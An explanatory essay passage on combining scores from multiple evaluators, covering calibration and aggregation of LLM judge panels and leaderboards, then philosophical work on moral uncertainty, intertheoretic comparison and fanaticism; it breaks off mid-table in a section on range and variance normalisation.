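Suppose two judges score responses X, Y and Z from 1 to 10. To standardise the scores, we subtract each judge's mean (8 and 6) and divide by each judge's standard deviation (0.82 and 2.94).

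| | X | Y | Z | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | 9 | 8 | 7 | X |
| Judge 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 | Z |
| Mean score | 6 | 6.5 | 8.5 | Z |
| Mean standardised score | 0.10 | −0.17 | 0.07 | X |
| Sum of ranks (lower is better) | 4 | 4 | 4 | Tie |

The judges rank the responses in opposite orders, so all the responses have the same average rank. The mean score favours Z because judge 2's scores span seven points and judge 1's span only two. If one of judge 2's points is worth w of judge 1's, X gets 9 + 3w and Z gets 7 + 10w, so Z beats X whenever w is above 2/7, or about 0.29. The plain mean sets w to 1, while standardising the scores sets it to 0.28, which puts X slightly ahead of Z.

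Judge 2 may have noticed a serious mistake in X that judge 1 missed, or it may give extreme scores to everything. We could learn more about how it usually scores by looking at hundreds of other responses it has judged, but we can learn very little from three.

A judge's offset can change which response has the highest mean only if different judges score different responses. If only judge 1 scored X and only judge 2 scored Y, X would win by 9 to 5, perhaps only because judge 2 is stricter. The main method Li and colleagues propose has this weakness because it predicts which judges will be reliable for each text and averages only their scores. A text can therefore get a low mean because its judges were strict.

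### How judges use their scales

Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, had 12 judges rate responses to 5,000 prompts, ten times each. Even the most consistent judges gave a response their most frequent rating in only 70–80% of runs, and the least consistent did so in 40–50%. The ratings also bunched near the top of the scale. Each prompt had a chosen and a rejected response, and some judges gave even the rejected ones an average of 7 to 8 out of 10.

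Bunching leads to ties. The next table shows how often two of the judges agreed with the preferences of another language model, GPT-4:

| Judge | Scale | Preferred response scored higher | Tie | Preferred response scored lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 1–5 | 50.1% | 42.5% | 7.4% |
| Llama 3 70B | 1–10 | 61.2% | 27.1% | 11.7% |
| InternLM2.5 20B | 1–5 | 16.9% | 69.0% | 14.1% |
| InternLM2.5 20B | 1–10 | 34.3% | 33.8% | 31.9% |

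The ten-point scale produced fewer ties, but for InternLM the extra distinctions were wrong about as often as they were right. A judge that often gives ties has little influence on how a panel's mean ranks the responses, because equal scores add the same amount to each response's mean.

Judges' scores also cluster on particular numbers. Licht, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs*, asked models to rate political texts from 1 to 9. When Llama 3.3 70B rated how negative campaign advertisements were, it gave most of them a 1 or an 8. The most common numbers differed between models, and even models from the same family often agreed only moderately. Averaging the possible scores, weighted by the probability the model gave each one, improved the ratings. This helps less when a model puts nearly all its probability on one number, as larger models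 tended to do.

Judges differ most in level, meaning how high they score on average. In *Right Order, Wrong Scale*, Lyu and Thompson (2026) compared the scores of 33 judges with 4,501 ratings by workers who had experience in the relevant occupation. They counted each combination of model, prompt and settings as a separate judge. The workers rated AI responses to workplace tasks from 1 to 9, where 7 meant just good enough to use without edits. Twenty-nine of the judges were stricter than the workers on average. The median judge scored responses 1.18 points lower than the workers did, and the strictest, Claude Opus 4.7, scored them 3.23 points lower. Two judges scored them about 1.2 points higher than the workers did.

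As a result, the workers rated 61.1% of the responses acceptable, while individual judges accepted anywhere from 3.0% to 97.9%. Yet 25 of the 33 judges ranked at least 60% of pairs the same way the workers did, counting each tie as half. A judge can also be close to the workers' average score and still accept a different share of responses. GPT-OSS-120B scored only 0.12 points above the workers on average, but its scores clustered around the threshold, and it accepted 78% of the responses.

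Li and colleagues also found gaps between judges' average scores and human averages, and the gaps tended to be larger for weaker judges. Subtracting a fixed number from each judge's scores would not correct them, because the gap isn't constant for a given judge. To match human ratings, Li and colleagues had to lower many of Gemini 2.5 Flash's top scores on one dataset and raise its bottom scores on another.

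### Calibrating judges to human ratings

The most common repair is isotonic regression, which finds the conversion from a judge's scores to human ratings that fits best without reversing the judge's order. Suppose people rate 40 responses, ten for each of the judge's scores of 6, 7, 8 and 9, and the average human ratings for the four groups are 3, 5, 4 and 8. The human average drops from 5 to 4 as the judge's score rises from 7 to 8, so the method pools those 20 responses and converts both scores to 4.5. The judge's 6 becomes 3, and its 9 becomes 8.

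A calibrated score estimates the average human rating of responses that receive the same raw score from the judge, so calibrated judges share the human raters' unit and level. Calibration also reduces the influence of uninformative judges. If a judge's scores are unrelated to human ratings, the best conversion gives every response the same number. This happened when Li and colleagues calibrated Llama 3.2 3B's scores for whether answers stuck to their sources.

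Calibration changes how a panel compares responses only if developers calibrate each judge before averaging. Calibrating the panel's mean afterwards corrects the level of the final score but can't reverse the order of two responses, which the judges with the widest spread of scores have already influenced more than the others.

Calibration reliably corrects a judge's average score. In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026), a panel of three judges scored diagnoses more strictly than medical experts did. The researchers used 330 expert-panel evaluations to fit a separate conversion for each judge and each of four criteria. This removed the average gap by construction and made the judges agree much more closely. Lyu and Thompson also removed nearly all of the average bias, but the calibrated scores still explained at most 8.5% of the variation in individual workers' ratings.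 Some of the remaining variation must reflect differences between workers, because only one worker rated each response.

Calibration's effect on ranking is less clear. Li and colleagues calibrated each judge separately on each dataset. Their panel's rank correlation with human ratings (Kendall's τ) rose from 0.67 to 0.69 on one task and fell from 0.49 to 0.46 on another, changes about as large as the variation between repeated runs. The correlation can fall because calibration merges scores that were distinct, and because calibrating each dataset separately changes how responses from different datasets compare. Gemini 2.5 Flash's correlation on one set of summaries fell from 0.62 to 0.54 after calibration changed many 5s to 4s.

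No fixed number of labels is enough for every task. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) found that isotonic regression memorised its calibration data when judges' combined scores took only a few distinct values. When labels are scarce, the paper recommends Platt scaling, which fits a simple S-shaped curve. Zhu, Xie and Rao (2026) point out in *A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels* that developers also need labels to choose the panel and check the result.

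Estimating the average human rating for every combination of judges' scores would capture interactions between judges, but most combinations could have no labels, since seven judges using a five-point scale can produce 78,125 of them. Zhu and colleagues compared this method with simpler ones, such as weighted averages, on four datasets with five label budgets each. The simpler methods had lower error in 16 of the 20 cases, and the difference was statistically clear in 11. New tasks usually need new labels too, and *Quantiles, Not Points* (2026) lists fitting one calibration across different tasks or rubrics as an open problem.

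### Learning the scales without human labels

*AGORA* uses no human labels. It infers each judge's thresholds and each item's hidden quality from the judges' scores alone. If item i has quality θᵢ, the probability that judge j rates it k or higher is

σ(aⱼθᵢ − tⱼₖ).

Here tⱼₖ is the judge's threshold for a rating of k, and aⱼ measures how strongly the judge's ratings depend on quality. Suppose a lenient judge and a strict judge both have aⱼ = 1, but their thresholds for a 4 are −1 and 1. An item of average quality (θ = 0) gets at least a 4 from the lenient judge 73% of the time and from the strict judge 27% of the time, so a 4 from the strict judge is better evidence of quality. If aⱼ is close to zero, the judge's ratings barely affect the model's estimate of quality. On a five-point scale, the model has only five parameters to fit per judge, which are four thresholds and aⱼ.

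Because the model corrects the scales and also decides how much to trust each judge, the researchers measured the two effects separately. The table gives rank correlations (Spearman's ρ) with human ratings for a panel of five judges:

| Items scored | Plain mean | Scales corrected, equal trust | Scales corrected, learned trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,600 summaries | 0.521 | 0.533 | 0.556 |
| 50 summaries | 0.526 | 0.540 | 0.550 |
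| 360 dialogue replies | 0.672 | 0.672 | 0.705 |
| 50 dialogue replies | 0.668 | 0.684 | 0.696 |

On the full datasets, most or all of the improvement came from trusting some judges more than others. Correcting the scales mattered more on the small datasets. The five judges also differed unusually widely in reliability, and across 30 randomly chosen panels the average improvement over the plain mean was never more than 0.01. The method's main benefit may be protection against bad judges. Adding as many as eight judges that gave random ratings lowered the plain mean's correlation for summaries from 0.536 to 0.436, while *AGORA*'s stayed above 0.54.

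Without human labels, no method can detect whether a whole panel is too strict. *AGORA* converts its quality estimates back into ratings by averaging the judges' expected ratings, so if every judge is a point too strict, the final ratings will be about a point too low. Developers who want to know how many responses are acceptable still need human ratings.

Asking judges to compare two responses avoids rating scales, but not differences in scale. A judge can report a probability that one response is better, and one judge's 90% may mean no more than another's 70%. Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Who can we trust?*, prove that the usual ways of pooling these probabilities ignore this problem. Let pₖ be the probability that judge k gives to response i beating response j, and let d be the difference between the responses' Bradley-Terry scores. If we fit one set of scores to K judges, the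 loss for this pair is the sum over judges of

−pₖ log σ(d) − (1 − pₖ) log σ(−d).

The logarithms are the same for every judge, so the sum is K times the loss for a single judge who reports the average probability. Two judges who report 90% and 50% therefore have the same effect as two who both report 70%. Fitting one set of scores to all the judges gives the same result as averaging their probabilities first, and both methods assume that every judge's probabilities are calibrated the same way.

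To relax this assumption, Qian and colleagues replace σ(d) with σ(βₖd), where βₖ is judge k's sharpness (they use its inverse). For a score difference of 1, a judge with sharpness 2 outputs 88%, and one with sharpness ½ outputs 62%. Suppose the sharper judge gives i a 75% chance of being better than j, and the other gives it 20%. The average is 47.5%, which favours j. But if we know each judge's sharpness and have only this pair, the fitted scores favour i, because each judge's distance from 50% is weighted by its sharpness (2 × 0.25 against ½ × 0.30).

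The model learns sharpness and scores together, without human labels, but it works only with judges that provide probabilities. In a test with eight small judges, the average rank correlation with human scores for summaries was 0.452 for averaged probabilities, 0.494 for an ordinary Bradley-Terry fit and 0.505 for a fit with the sharpness parameters. Adjusting each judge's probabilities using human labels gave 0.502, even though the researchers fitted those adjustments on the test data.

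The step from 0.452 to 0.494 is surprising. When judges compare every pair, a Bradley-Terry fit ranks responses by their average share of wins, so it should give the same ranking as averaging. The difference probably arose because the researchers corrected for the order in which judges saw the two responses before the Bradley-Terry fits but not before averaging. The sharpness parameters seem to have added only about 0.01.

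Giving sharper judges more influence is reasonable if all the judges are estimating the same quality and the sharper ones are more accurate. In this test, sharpness correlated with accuracy at 0.72. The same weighting would be much harder to justify for people who want different things.

### Biases that judges share

A judge can also be consistent and wrong. If every judge gives an 8 to both a good concise answer and a mediocre padded one, rescaling cannot separate them, because equal scores stay equal. Shin and Sala (2026) prove in *VoirDire* that collecting more scores may not reveal the problem. In their simplest model, judges' scores depend on quality and on one irrelevant feature, such as length. The two vary independently with the same distribution, and their effects are equally strong but follow different patterns across judges. Swapping the labels "quality" and "length" would leave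 the predicted distribution of scores unchanged.

Shin and Sala get the missing information by adding formatting to responses, removing redundant words or swapping the order of two answers, while trying to keep the quality the same. The judges score both versions. If adding bullet points raises judge 1's score by two points and leaves judge 2's unchanged, the method gives judge 2 more weight. It also reduces the combinations of scores that changed most.

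The researchers tested panels of 11 or 20 small judges on 12 datasets. On 11 of the datasets, the method beat every existing way of combining the judges, though often by a small margin. Its average error in predicting the star ratings of Yelp reviews was 0.51 stars, compared with 0.69 for the best existing method and 1.09 for the plain mean. For summaries, the corresponding errors were 0.70, 0.73 and 0.75. Creating the altered versions takes no human labels, but they used a labelled validation set to choose among the alterations and tune the method.

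This approach only finds biases that someone thought to test for, and a rewrite that makes an answer clearer also changes its quality. Reweighting also can't help if the ratio of sensitivity to length to sensitivity to quality is the same for every judge, because any combination of their scores will have that ratio too. Developers can instead include response length when converting judges' scores to human ratings, which improved the ranking in experiments in *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025). This requires human labels, but it can separate two responses of different lengths with identical scores.

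### Averaging across tasks on leaderboards

Leaderboards combine models' results across tasks much as panels combine scores across judges. They often rank models by average accuracy. *Vote'n'Rank* (Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2022) calls this averaging an unspoken utilitarian principle and proposes voting rules instead.

*Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (Zhang and Hardt, 2024) compares cardinal benchmarks, which average scores, with ordinal benchmarks, which use only each task's ranking of the models. Zhang and Hardt test cardinal benchmarks by replacing some of a task's correct answers with random ones. Suppose two models score 90% and 70% on yes-or-no questions. If we randomise half of the answer key, their expected scores fall to 70% and 60%. The order stays the same, but the gap halves, as it would if we halved every score on the task.

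Zhang and Hardt then searched for the mixture of noise levels that would change each benchmark's overall ranking most. On OpenLLM, a leaderboard that averaged openly available models' scores on six tasks, they could reverse 13% of the pairs among the top 100 models and move one model by 45% of the length of the ranking, even when they kept at least half of every answer key.

Zhang and Hardt call these changes irrelevant because the models' ranking on each task stays the same. But if an extra correct answer is worth the same on every task, halving one task's unit discards relevant information. They doubt that its worth is the same across tasks, because improvement may be much easier on some than others. They also search for the worst case, so their result shows how much the ranking depends on the tasks' units, not how wrong the published ranking is.

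Across benchmarks, the share of model pairs whose order could be reversed had a correlation of 0.96 with how much the tasks disagreed about the models. Some such relationship is inevitable, because if all the tasks rank the models identically, no choice of units can change the overall order.

Ordinal benchmarks avoid the problem with units, but their rankings can depend on which other models take part. HELM, a benchmark from Stanford University, ranks models by how often they beat the others. In an example from Zhang and Hardt, three models compete on nine tasks:

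| Number of tasks | Ranking of three models | Ranking after adding model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 4, 3 |
| 3 | 2, 3, 1 | 2, 4, 3, 1 |
| 2 | 3, 1, 2 | 3, 1, 2, 4 |

Models 1 and 2 are tied at ten wins each before model 4 is added. Model 2 beats model 4 on all nine tasks and model 1 beats it on six, so model 2 now leads by 19 wins to 16. Adding model 4 doesn't change how the original three models rank against each other on any task.

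To see how much this matters in practice, Zhang and Hardt took the top fifth of the models on 11 ordinal benchmarks and looked for lower-ranked models whose inclusion would reorder them. On more than half of the benchmarks, they could move a model by at least half the length of the top-fifth list. But seven benchmarks had only 26 models, so the list had about five models and half its length was two places.

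*How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) studies how rankings can be changed deliberately by training a model on a benchmark's own data. A benchmark can at least keep the choice of other models from affecting a comparison if it ranks each pair by which model wins on more tasks. In the nine-task example, model 1 beats model 2 on six tasks whether or not model 4 is included. But model 2 beats model 3 on seven tasks and model 3 beats model 1 on five, so the majorities form a cycle. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) studies when benchmarks can avoid such cycles. With an odd number of tasks, cycles can't occur if we can arrange the models along a line so that each task ranks models lower as we move away from its top-ranked model in either direction.

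On leaderboards such as LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena), users take the place of tasks, and a Bradley-Terry fit combines their votes into one score per model. Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues (2026), in *Pluralistic Leaderboards*, argue that a single score can misrepresent users who want different things. They propose that, for any model outside the top k, no more than roughly one user in k should prefer it to every model in the top k. If 30% of users mainly write code and prefer the model in 15th place to everything in the top ten, the top ten fails this test. They show with LMArena's data that standard Bradley-Terry rankings can fail it. They also design a ranking method that passes. The number of comparisons it needs per user grows only slightly faster than k.

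## Whether moral theories share a unit

Developers can check a judge's scores against human ratings, but nobody has a list of correct answers for checking moral theories. A person can know every relevant fact about what each option would do and still be unsure whether animals matter morally, or whether lying is ever right. Philosophers call this *moral uncertainty*, and people have to act despite it.

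The best-known proposal is to maximise expected choice-worthiness. If pᵢ is the probability a person gives to theory i, and CWᵢ(A) is the choice-worthiness of option A according to that theory, the expected choice-worthiness of A is

p₁CW₁(A) + p₂CW₂(A) + … + pₙCWₙ(A),

and the person should choose the option for which this sum is highest. MacAskill and Ord (2018), in *Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?*, defend the rule for cases in which it is possible to compute the sum.

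Their main reason is that we already treat other kinds of uncertainty this way. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord set out this argument at length in *Moral Uncertainty* (2020). If we don't know the thousandth digit of π, it is reasonable to pay up to 10 cents for a bet that pays $1 if the digit is 7, even though the digit could not have been different. Someone who wonders whether a chicken counts as a person may not know whether they are unsure what chickens experience or what makes something a person. It would be odd if the right decision about eating chicken depended on which it was.

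An example adapted from *Normative Uncertainty* (MacAskill, 2014) shows what the rule requires. Susan, a doctor, has one dose of a drug and three patients with the same illness, a human and two chimpanzees. She thinks two moral theories are equally likely. On the first, chimpanzees' welfare has no moral value, and on the second, it matters as much as human welfare. The full dose would cure either the human or both chimpanzees. Splitting it would almost cure the human and half cure each chimpanzee. In the last column, one point on the second theory is worth w points on the first.

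| Who gets the drug | Chimpanzees don't matter | Chimpanzees matter | Expected choice-worthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The human | 100 | 100 | 50 + 50w |
| All three | 99 | 199 | 49.5 + 99.5w |
| The chimpanzees | 0 | 200 | 100w |

(MacAskill's table has 0 in place of the second 100, but curing the human is supposed to be worth 100 on both theories.)

Splitting the dose is best whenever the exchange rate w is between 1/99 and 99, so Susan hardly needs to know it. But if the dose can't be split, she should treat the chimpanzees if w is above 1 and the human if it is below 1.

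### The case against a common unit

Sceptics argue that w has no correct value. Their argument has three steps:

1. A theory's own judgments determine at most an interval scale. As with von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, its judgments about gambles can fix the relative sizes of its gaps, but not its unit or zero.
2. Nothing outside the theories connects one theory's unit to another's.
3. Changing one theory's unit can change which option has the highest expected choice-worthiness. There is therefore no fact about which option that is.

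The first and third steps hold for any evaluators with interval scales, so the dispute is about the second. James Hudson concluded in 1989 that people cannot hedge between moral theories. In 1996, Edward Gracely called attempts to weigh rival theories' verdicts "ultimately meaningless and fruitless" and recommended following whichever theory is most likely to be right. Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman defended a refined version of that advice in 2014.

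Brian Hedden argued in 2016 that even closely related theories resist comparison. On the total view, we should maximise the sum of everyone's happiness, and on the average view, we should maximise happiness per person. Suppose a policy would raise the world's population from 6 billion to 24 billion but halve average happiness. If average happiness starts at 1, the total rises by 6 billion and the average falls by ½. If we count a point of total happiness as equal to a point of average happiness, the policy is right unless we give the total view a probability below about one in 12 billion.

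We could instead choose the units so that making one of today's 6 billion people happier is equally valuable on both views. The stakes are only twice as high on the total view as on the average view, so someone who is more than two-thirds confident in the average view should reject the policy. But this exchange rate depends on today's population, and a large enough population increase would still make the total view outweigh the average view. Hedden concludes that one view will dominate the other whatever rate we choose.

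MacAskill and colleagues reply that such examples show at most that some theories can't be compared. Other comparisons seem obvious. If two versions of utilitarianism differ only in whether animals count, saving a human life seems equally important under both, which would make w equal to 1 in Susan's case. People also compare their old moral view with their new one when they say that stealing from big companies seems much worse to them than it used to.

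A sceptic could answer that such remarks are only about rank. For example, stealing may have moved from just above jaywalking to just below assault on a person's list of wrongs. MacAskill and colleagues respond that rank can't explain why hedging seems sensible. Someone who thinks that eating chicken is probably fine, but might be a serious wrong, has a reason to avoid it only if the possible wrong is large compared with the pleasure of the meal. This makes it harder to dismiss every comparison, but an intuition that a unit exists doesn't explain where the unit comes from. MacAskill and colleagues also appeal to comparisons of the strength of different people's preferences, which Arrow rejected.

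### Common ground between theories

Jacob Ross and Andrew Sepielli both suggested finding a unit by looking for something on which two theories agree. In Sepielli's version, we look for three options, A, B and C, for which both theories give the same ratio between the gap from A to B and the gap from B to C. We then assume that each gap is equally large on both theories, which gives an exchange rate between the theories.

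The method can give several rates for the same two theories. MacAskill and colleagues show this by comparing utilitarianism with prioritarianism, the view that benefits matter more when they go to people who are worse off. Suppose the utilitarian values a life by its length in years and the prioritarian by the square root of its length. We can save both, one or neither of two 16-year-olds, and anyone we save will live nine more years. On both theories, saving the second person adds as much value as saving the first, so the method applies. Saving one person is worth 9 to the utilitarian and √25 − √16 = 1 to the prioritarian, so a prioritarian point is worth 9 utilitarian points. If the two people are 64, saving one is still worth 9 to the utilitarian but √73 − √64 ≈ 0.54 to the prioritarian, so the rate is about 16.5. Sepielli later abandoned the proposal because of this objection.

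Tarsney (2018), in *Intertheoretic value comparison*, makes a more modest proposal, which is to compare only theories that share sufficiently strong principles. If two theories both value beauty, for example, we should assume that beauty is equally valuable on both unless we have a reason to think otherwise. This assumption can also lead to a contradiction. Suppose a person takes three theories seriously:

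- On the first, a unit of pleasure is worth a unit of knowledge.
- On the second, a unit of knowledge is worth a unit of beauty.
- On the third, a unit of beauty is worth two units of pleasure.

If each good keeps its value from theory to theory, we get the contradiction that one unit of pleasure is worth two units of pleasure. Tarsney avoids this by requiring the person to have a belief that explains why a good is worth more on one theory than on another. MacAskill and colleagues object that this assumes what the sceptic denies, because the sceptic sees no need for any beliefs about how theories compare.

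The objection seems weaker when someone reaches a second theory by changing one part of the first, as Susan does. It is then natural to start by keeping the value of human welfare fixed, and the sceptic needs to give a reason for changing it. But it is hard to see what we could keep fixed when comparing utilitarianism with a theory of absolute rights.

### Amplified theories and a universal scale

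MacAskill and colleagues propose instead that choice-worthiness has an absolute size. The differences in choice-worthiness between options can then have the same relative sizes in two theories but different absolute sizes. If every difference is larger by the same factor in one theory, that theory is an *amplified* version of the other.

In the main example, Sophie believes that her friends' and family's welfare matters more than strangers' welfare, say ten times as much, with values of 10 and 1. She then comes to think that everyone's welfare matters equally, which could happen in two ways. She might decide that personal relationships add no value, so everyone's welfare has a value of 1. Or she might decide that she is related to all of humanity in the way she thought she was related to her family, so everyone's welfare has a value of 10. The two theories rank all options identically, even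 when outcomes are uncertain. But it would make sense for Sophie to feel disappointed in the first case and newly connected to strangers in the second.

The difference also affects what she should do if she has doubts about both. Suppose she gives one of these theories a probability of 20% and the remaining 80% to a theory on which breaking a certain promise is wrong by 10 points. Breaking it would help ten strangers by one unit each. If everyone's welfare has a value of 1, the expected gain is 0.2 × 10 = 2 and the expected loss is 0.8 × 10 = 8, so she should keep the promise. If everyone's welfare has a value of 10, the expected gain is 0.2 × 100 = 20 and the expected loss is still 8, so she should break it.

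MacAskill and colleagues borrow from the philosophy of physics to explain what the absolute size could be. Some philosophers think facts about mass are only facts about which objects are heavier than others and by what ratio. On that view, it makes no sense to imagine a universe just like ours in which everything is twice as massive. Others, including Brent Mundy, think each object has its own quantity of mass, and that these quantities explain the ratios. MacAskill and colleagues take the second view of choice-worthiness. On their account, an option would have one quantity of choice-worthiness if one theory were true and another if a different theory were true, and we can compare the two directly.

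This would make the sceptic's second premise false, but we still wouldn't know the exchange rate. MacAskill and colleagues acknowledge this, and recommend treating each amplification as a separate theory and dividing one's confidence between them, using the same intuitions and arguments as in the rest of ethics. Sophie, for example, should favour the less amplified theory if she changed her mind because it was simpler.

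When Susan spreads her confidence over several amplifications, her decision can depend on which theory's unit she uses. Suppose she can't split the dose and thinks w is equally likely to be 9 or 1/9. In the first theory's unit, the average value of w is about 4.6, so she should treat the chimpanzees. In the second theory's unit, a point on the first theory is worth either 1/9 or 9 points, which also averages about 4.6, so she should treat the human. To get a single answer, she needs to divide her confidence between absolute sizes for both theories, not just between ratios. A universal scale makes this possible in principle, but few people could say how large their moral theories are in absolute terms.

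### Starting from decisions under uncertainty

Another approach derives the exchange rate from judgments about what an uncertain person should do. Suppose Susan can't split the dose and judges that she should treat the chimpanzees as long as she is at least 25% confident that they matter. At 25%, the two options are equally good, so 0.75 × 100 = 0.25 × 100w, and w is 3. Ross suggested this method as well.

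Riedener (2019), in *Constructivism about Intertheoretic Comparisons*, argues that a comparison between two moral theories is only the result of ideal deliberation about what to do, guided by certain epistemic norms. One norm he discusses is to revise one's beliefs as little as necessary. On this view, no facts about how theories compare exist independently of morally uncertain people. The account is simpler than a universal scale because it doesn't require absolute quantities of choice-worthiness.

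MacAskill and colleagues object that Ross's method gets the explanation backwards, and the same objection applies here. In their example, Kate is 80% confident in common-sense views about how to spend her money and 20% confident that she has a strong duty to give much of it to people in extreme poverty. We can already see that more is at stake if the duty exists, and that is why it seems that she should give. The method instead works out the stakes from the judgment that she should give.

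This is persuasive in Kate's case. It is less persuasive where we have no prior sense of the stakes, such as a conflict between utilitarianism and a theory of rights, but there we may have no confident judgment about what to do either. If we do have one, the method is still useful, because a rate derived from one decision applies to every other decision involving the same theories and can expose inconsistencies. But it can't tell people who start with different judgments which of them is right. Harsanyi's theorem likewise doesn't determine the weights.

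### Theories that only rank options

All these proposals assume that each theory has an interval scale, but some theories may not have one. According to Kant, murder is worse than lying, and lying is worse than failing to help someone in need. MacAskill and colleagues think it makes no sense to ask whether, on Kant's view, the gap between murder and lying is larger than the gap between lying and failing to help.

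On MacAskill and colleagues' reading of Kant's theory, we can't use gambles to compare the gap between murder and lying with the gap between lying and failing to help. We would need a probability p at which lying is exactly as bad as a gamble with a chance p of murder and a chance 1 − p of failing to help, and the theory has no such probability. Theories designed to match common sense may also lack an interval scale, because many people's intuitions about gambles violate expected utility theory.

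If even one theory a person takes seriously only ranks options, the sum is undefined, whether or not the other theories share a unit. In that case, MacAskill and colleagues use Borda scores in place of choice-worthiness. When theories have interval scales but no common unit, they equalise the theories' variance.

### Fanaticism

If moral theories did share a unit, a theory with high enough stakes could determine a person's decision even if they were almost certain it was false. Philosophers call this problem *fanaticism*.

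In an example from MacAskill and colleagues, Doug can save ten lives by telling a lie. He is 99% confident in utilitarianism, on which saving the lives has a value of 10 and the lie has a value of −0.01. He has 1% confidence in an absolutist theory on which lying is wrong whatever the consequences. If we represent this by giving the lie a value of minus infinity, its expected choice-worthiness is also minus infinity, and would be even if Doug's confidence in absolutism were one-billionth of 1%.

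Accepting this conclusion, as Ross considered doing, doesn't fix the rule, because Doug should also give some tiny probability to a theory on which letting the ten people die is infinitely wrong. Both options then score minus infinity, so the rule can't rank one above the other.

MacAskill and colleagues point out that the same problem affects ordinary uncertainty, for example about whether going to church leads to an infinitely good afterlife, and they expect the same solution to work for both. They also suggest two ways to soften it. Absolutism might be one of the theories that only rank options. Or the two theories might agree on how bad a lie is, rather than on how good it is to save a life. Lives would then have only a negligible value on the absolutist theory, enough to break ties between options that involve equally many lies. On the utilitarian theory, saving the ten people would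 outweigh the lie by 999 times the badness of a lie. Doug should then tell the lie if his confidence in this version of utilitarianism is more than 1/999 of his confidence in absolutism. (The book's figure is 1/99, which corresponds to a lie that costs 0.1.)

Finite stakes can have a similar effect. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (Szabo, Such and colleagues, 2023) describes a firefighting robot that has time to attend to only one of two rooms. One contains a collapsed person, and the other has a 50% chance of containing four residents. The robot assigns 99% probability to a utilitarian theory, which the vast majority of its stakeholders support. This theory favours the second room because going there would save two people on average. The robot assigns the other 1% to a theory on which rescuing a person in plain sight is close to an absolute duty.

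| | Utilitarian theory (99%) | Duty-based theory (1%) | Expected choice-worthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four possible residents | −1 | −10,000 | −100.99 |
| One visible person | −2 | −1,000 | −11.98 |

The robot goes to the visible person, although the theory that most of its stakeholders support favours the other room.

Szabo and colleagues formalise this worry by calling a rule *k-fanatical* if, whatever theories and options we start with, we can add theories with a total probability of at most k that determine the whole ranking, overriding the original theories. They prove that maximising expected choice-worthiness is k-fanatical for every k above zero. Suppose the original theories' average scores for any two options differ by at most D. A new theory with probability p will determine the ranking if its smallest gap between options is larger than (1 − p)D/p. This threshold is 99D at a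 probability of 1%, and about a million times D at one in a million. Ranking options by the lowest score any theory gives them is fanatical in the same sense, because it ignores probabilities.

They propose two alternatives, a trimmed mean and a median weighted by probability. The trimmed mean drops the highest and lowest scores for each option, up to a total probability of k at each end, and averages the rest. With either a 10% trim or the median, the robot goes to the room with four residents. The trimmed mean isn't fanatical for theories with a total probability of up to k, and the median isn't fanatical at all.

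Both alternatives have drawbacks. A theory with a probability of 51% always determines the median, even if the decision is trivial according to that theory and a grave wrong is at stake according to a theory with the other 49%. The trimmed mean can also reject an option that is better according to one theory and no worse according to any other. Suppose three theories with probabilities of 8%, 6% and 86% give option A scores of −10, −5 and 0, and option B scores of −4, −5 and 0. With a 10% trim, the rule drops the first theory from A's average and the second from B's. The remaining averages are about −0.33 for A and −0.34 for B, so the rule chooses A. Dropping exactly 10% of the probability at each end, splitting a theory where necessary, would avoid this.

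The alternatives to expected choice-worthiness require moral theories to share levels as well as units. Szabo and colleagues assume that all theories share units, levels and a zero, and they say that expected choice-worthiness makes the same assumption. But expected choice-worthiness is a weighted sum, which needs only common units.

Whether the robot's choice is a mistake depends on whether the numbers in the table can really be compared across theories. If we divide the duty-based theory's scores by 91, the robot goes to the other room. But if the stakes really are thousands of times higher on that theory, following it may be reasonable. MacAskill and colleagues compare this with physicist Edward Teller's worry before the first atomic test that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. A small chance of destroying the planet was a good reason to check the calculations, and declaring that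 the hypothesis had too much influence would not have reduced the danger. The comparison is fair, but physicists could test Teller's hypothesis with calculations, and nobody has a similar way to check a factor of 9,000 between two moral theories.

### A moral classifier built from three theories

In *Towards Theory-based Moral AI*, Takeshita, Rzepka and Araki (2023) used the rule in a working system. They trained three copies of a language model on datasets meant to represent utilitarianism, duty-based ethics and virtue ethics, then combined the copies' scores for short descriptions of actions. The raw scores had no common unit. The utilitarian model rated how pleasant a situation was for the person in it. The duty-based model gave the probability that an action was permissible. The virtue model chose the best-fitting word from a list of 695 character traits, and its score was how positive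 that word was.

The researchers put the scores on one scale by dividing each theory's scores by their standard deviation across the available actions. They gave all three theories equal weight because a survey of philosophers had found roughly equal support for them.

On a test of everyday moral judgments, the combined system was right 82.3% of the time, compared with 71.5% to 77.1% for the separate models. Its answers also matched the judgments of three doctoral students in philosophy on 14 of 16 pairs of actions. Delphi, a model trained directly on common-sense judgments, matched them on 13.

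Dividing by the standard deviation makes the pairs a poor test of expected choice-worthiness. With only two actions, it makes every gap between a model's scores the same size, however large the gap was originally. With equal weights, the system then takes a majority vote among the three models. This scale prevents any theory from being fanatical, but it also discards information about how much is at stake in each decision. Using that information was the reason for choosing choice-worthiness over votes.

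The higher accuracy on everyday judgments doesn't show that the scale was right either, because combining imperfect classifiers often improves accuracy when their mistakes differ. The evaluation didn't include moral dilemmas, where the theories are more likely to conflict and the exchange rate would matter most.

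## Rescaling evaluators to a common range or variance

Takeshita and colleagues divided each theory's scores by their standard deviation because there was no other basis for comparing the three scales, and developers often standardise judges' scores for the same reason. These methods derive the conversion between scales from the scores alone, so they produce one even when nobody knows how the scales compare.

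*Range normalisation* divides an evaluator's scores by the gap between its highest and lowest scores. *Variance normalisation* divides them by their standard deviation, so every evaluator's scores have a variance of 1. People usually subtract the lowest score or the mean as well, which doesn't affect how the totals rank the options.

Suppose we give theory 1 a probability of 48% and theory 2 a probability of 52%. The totals in this table weight each theory's rescaled scores by its probability:

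| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theory 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
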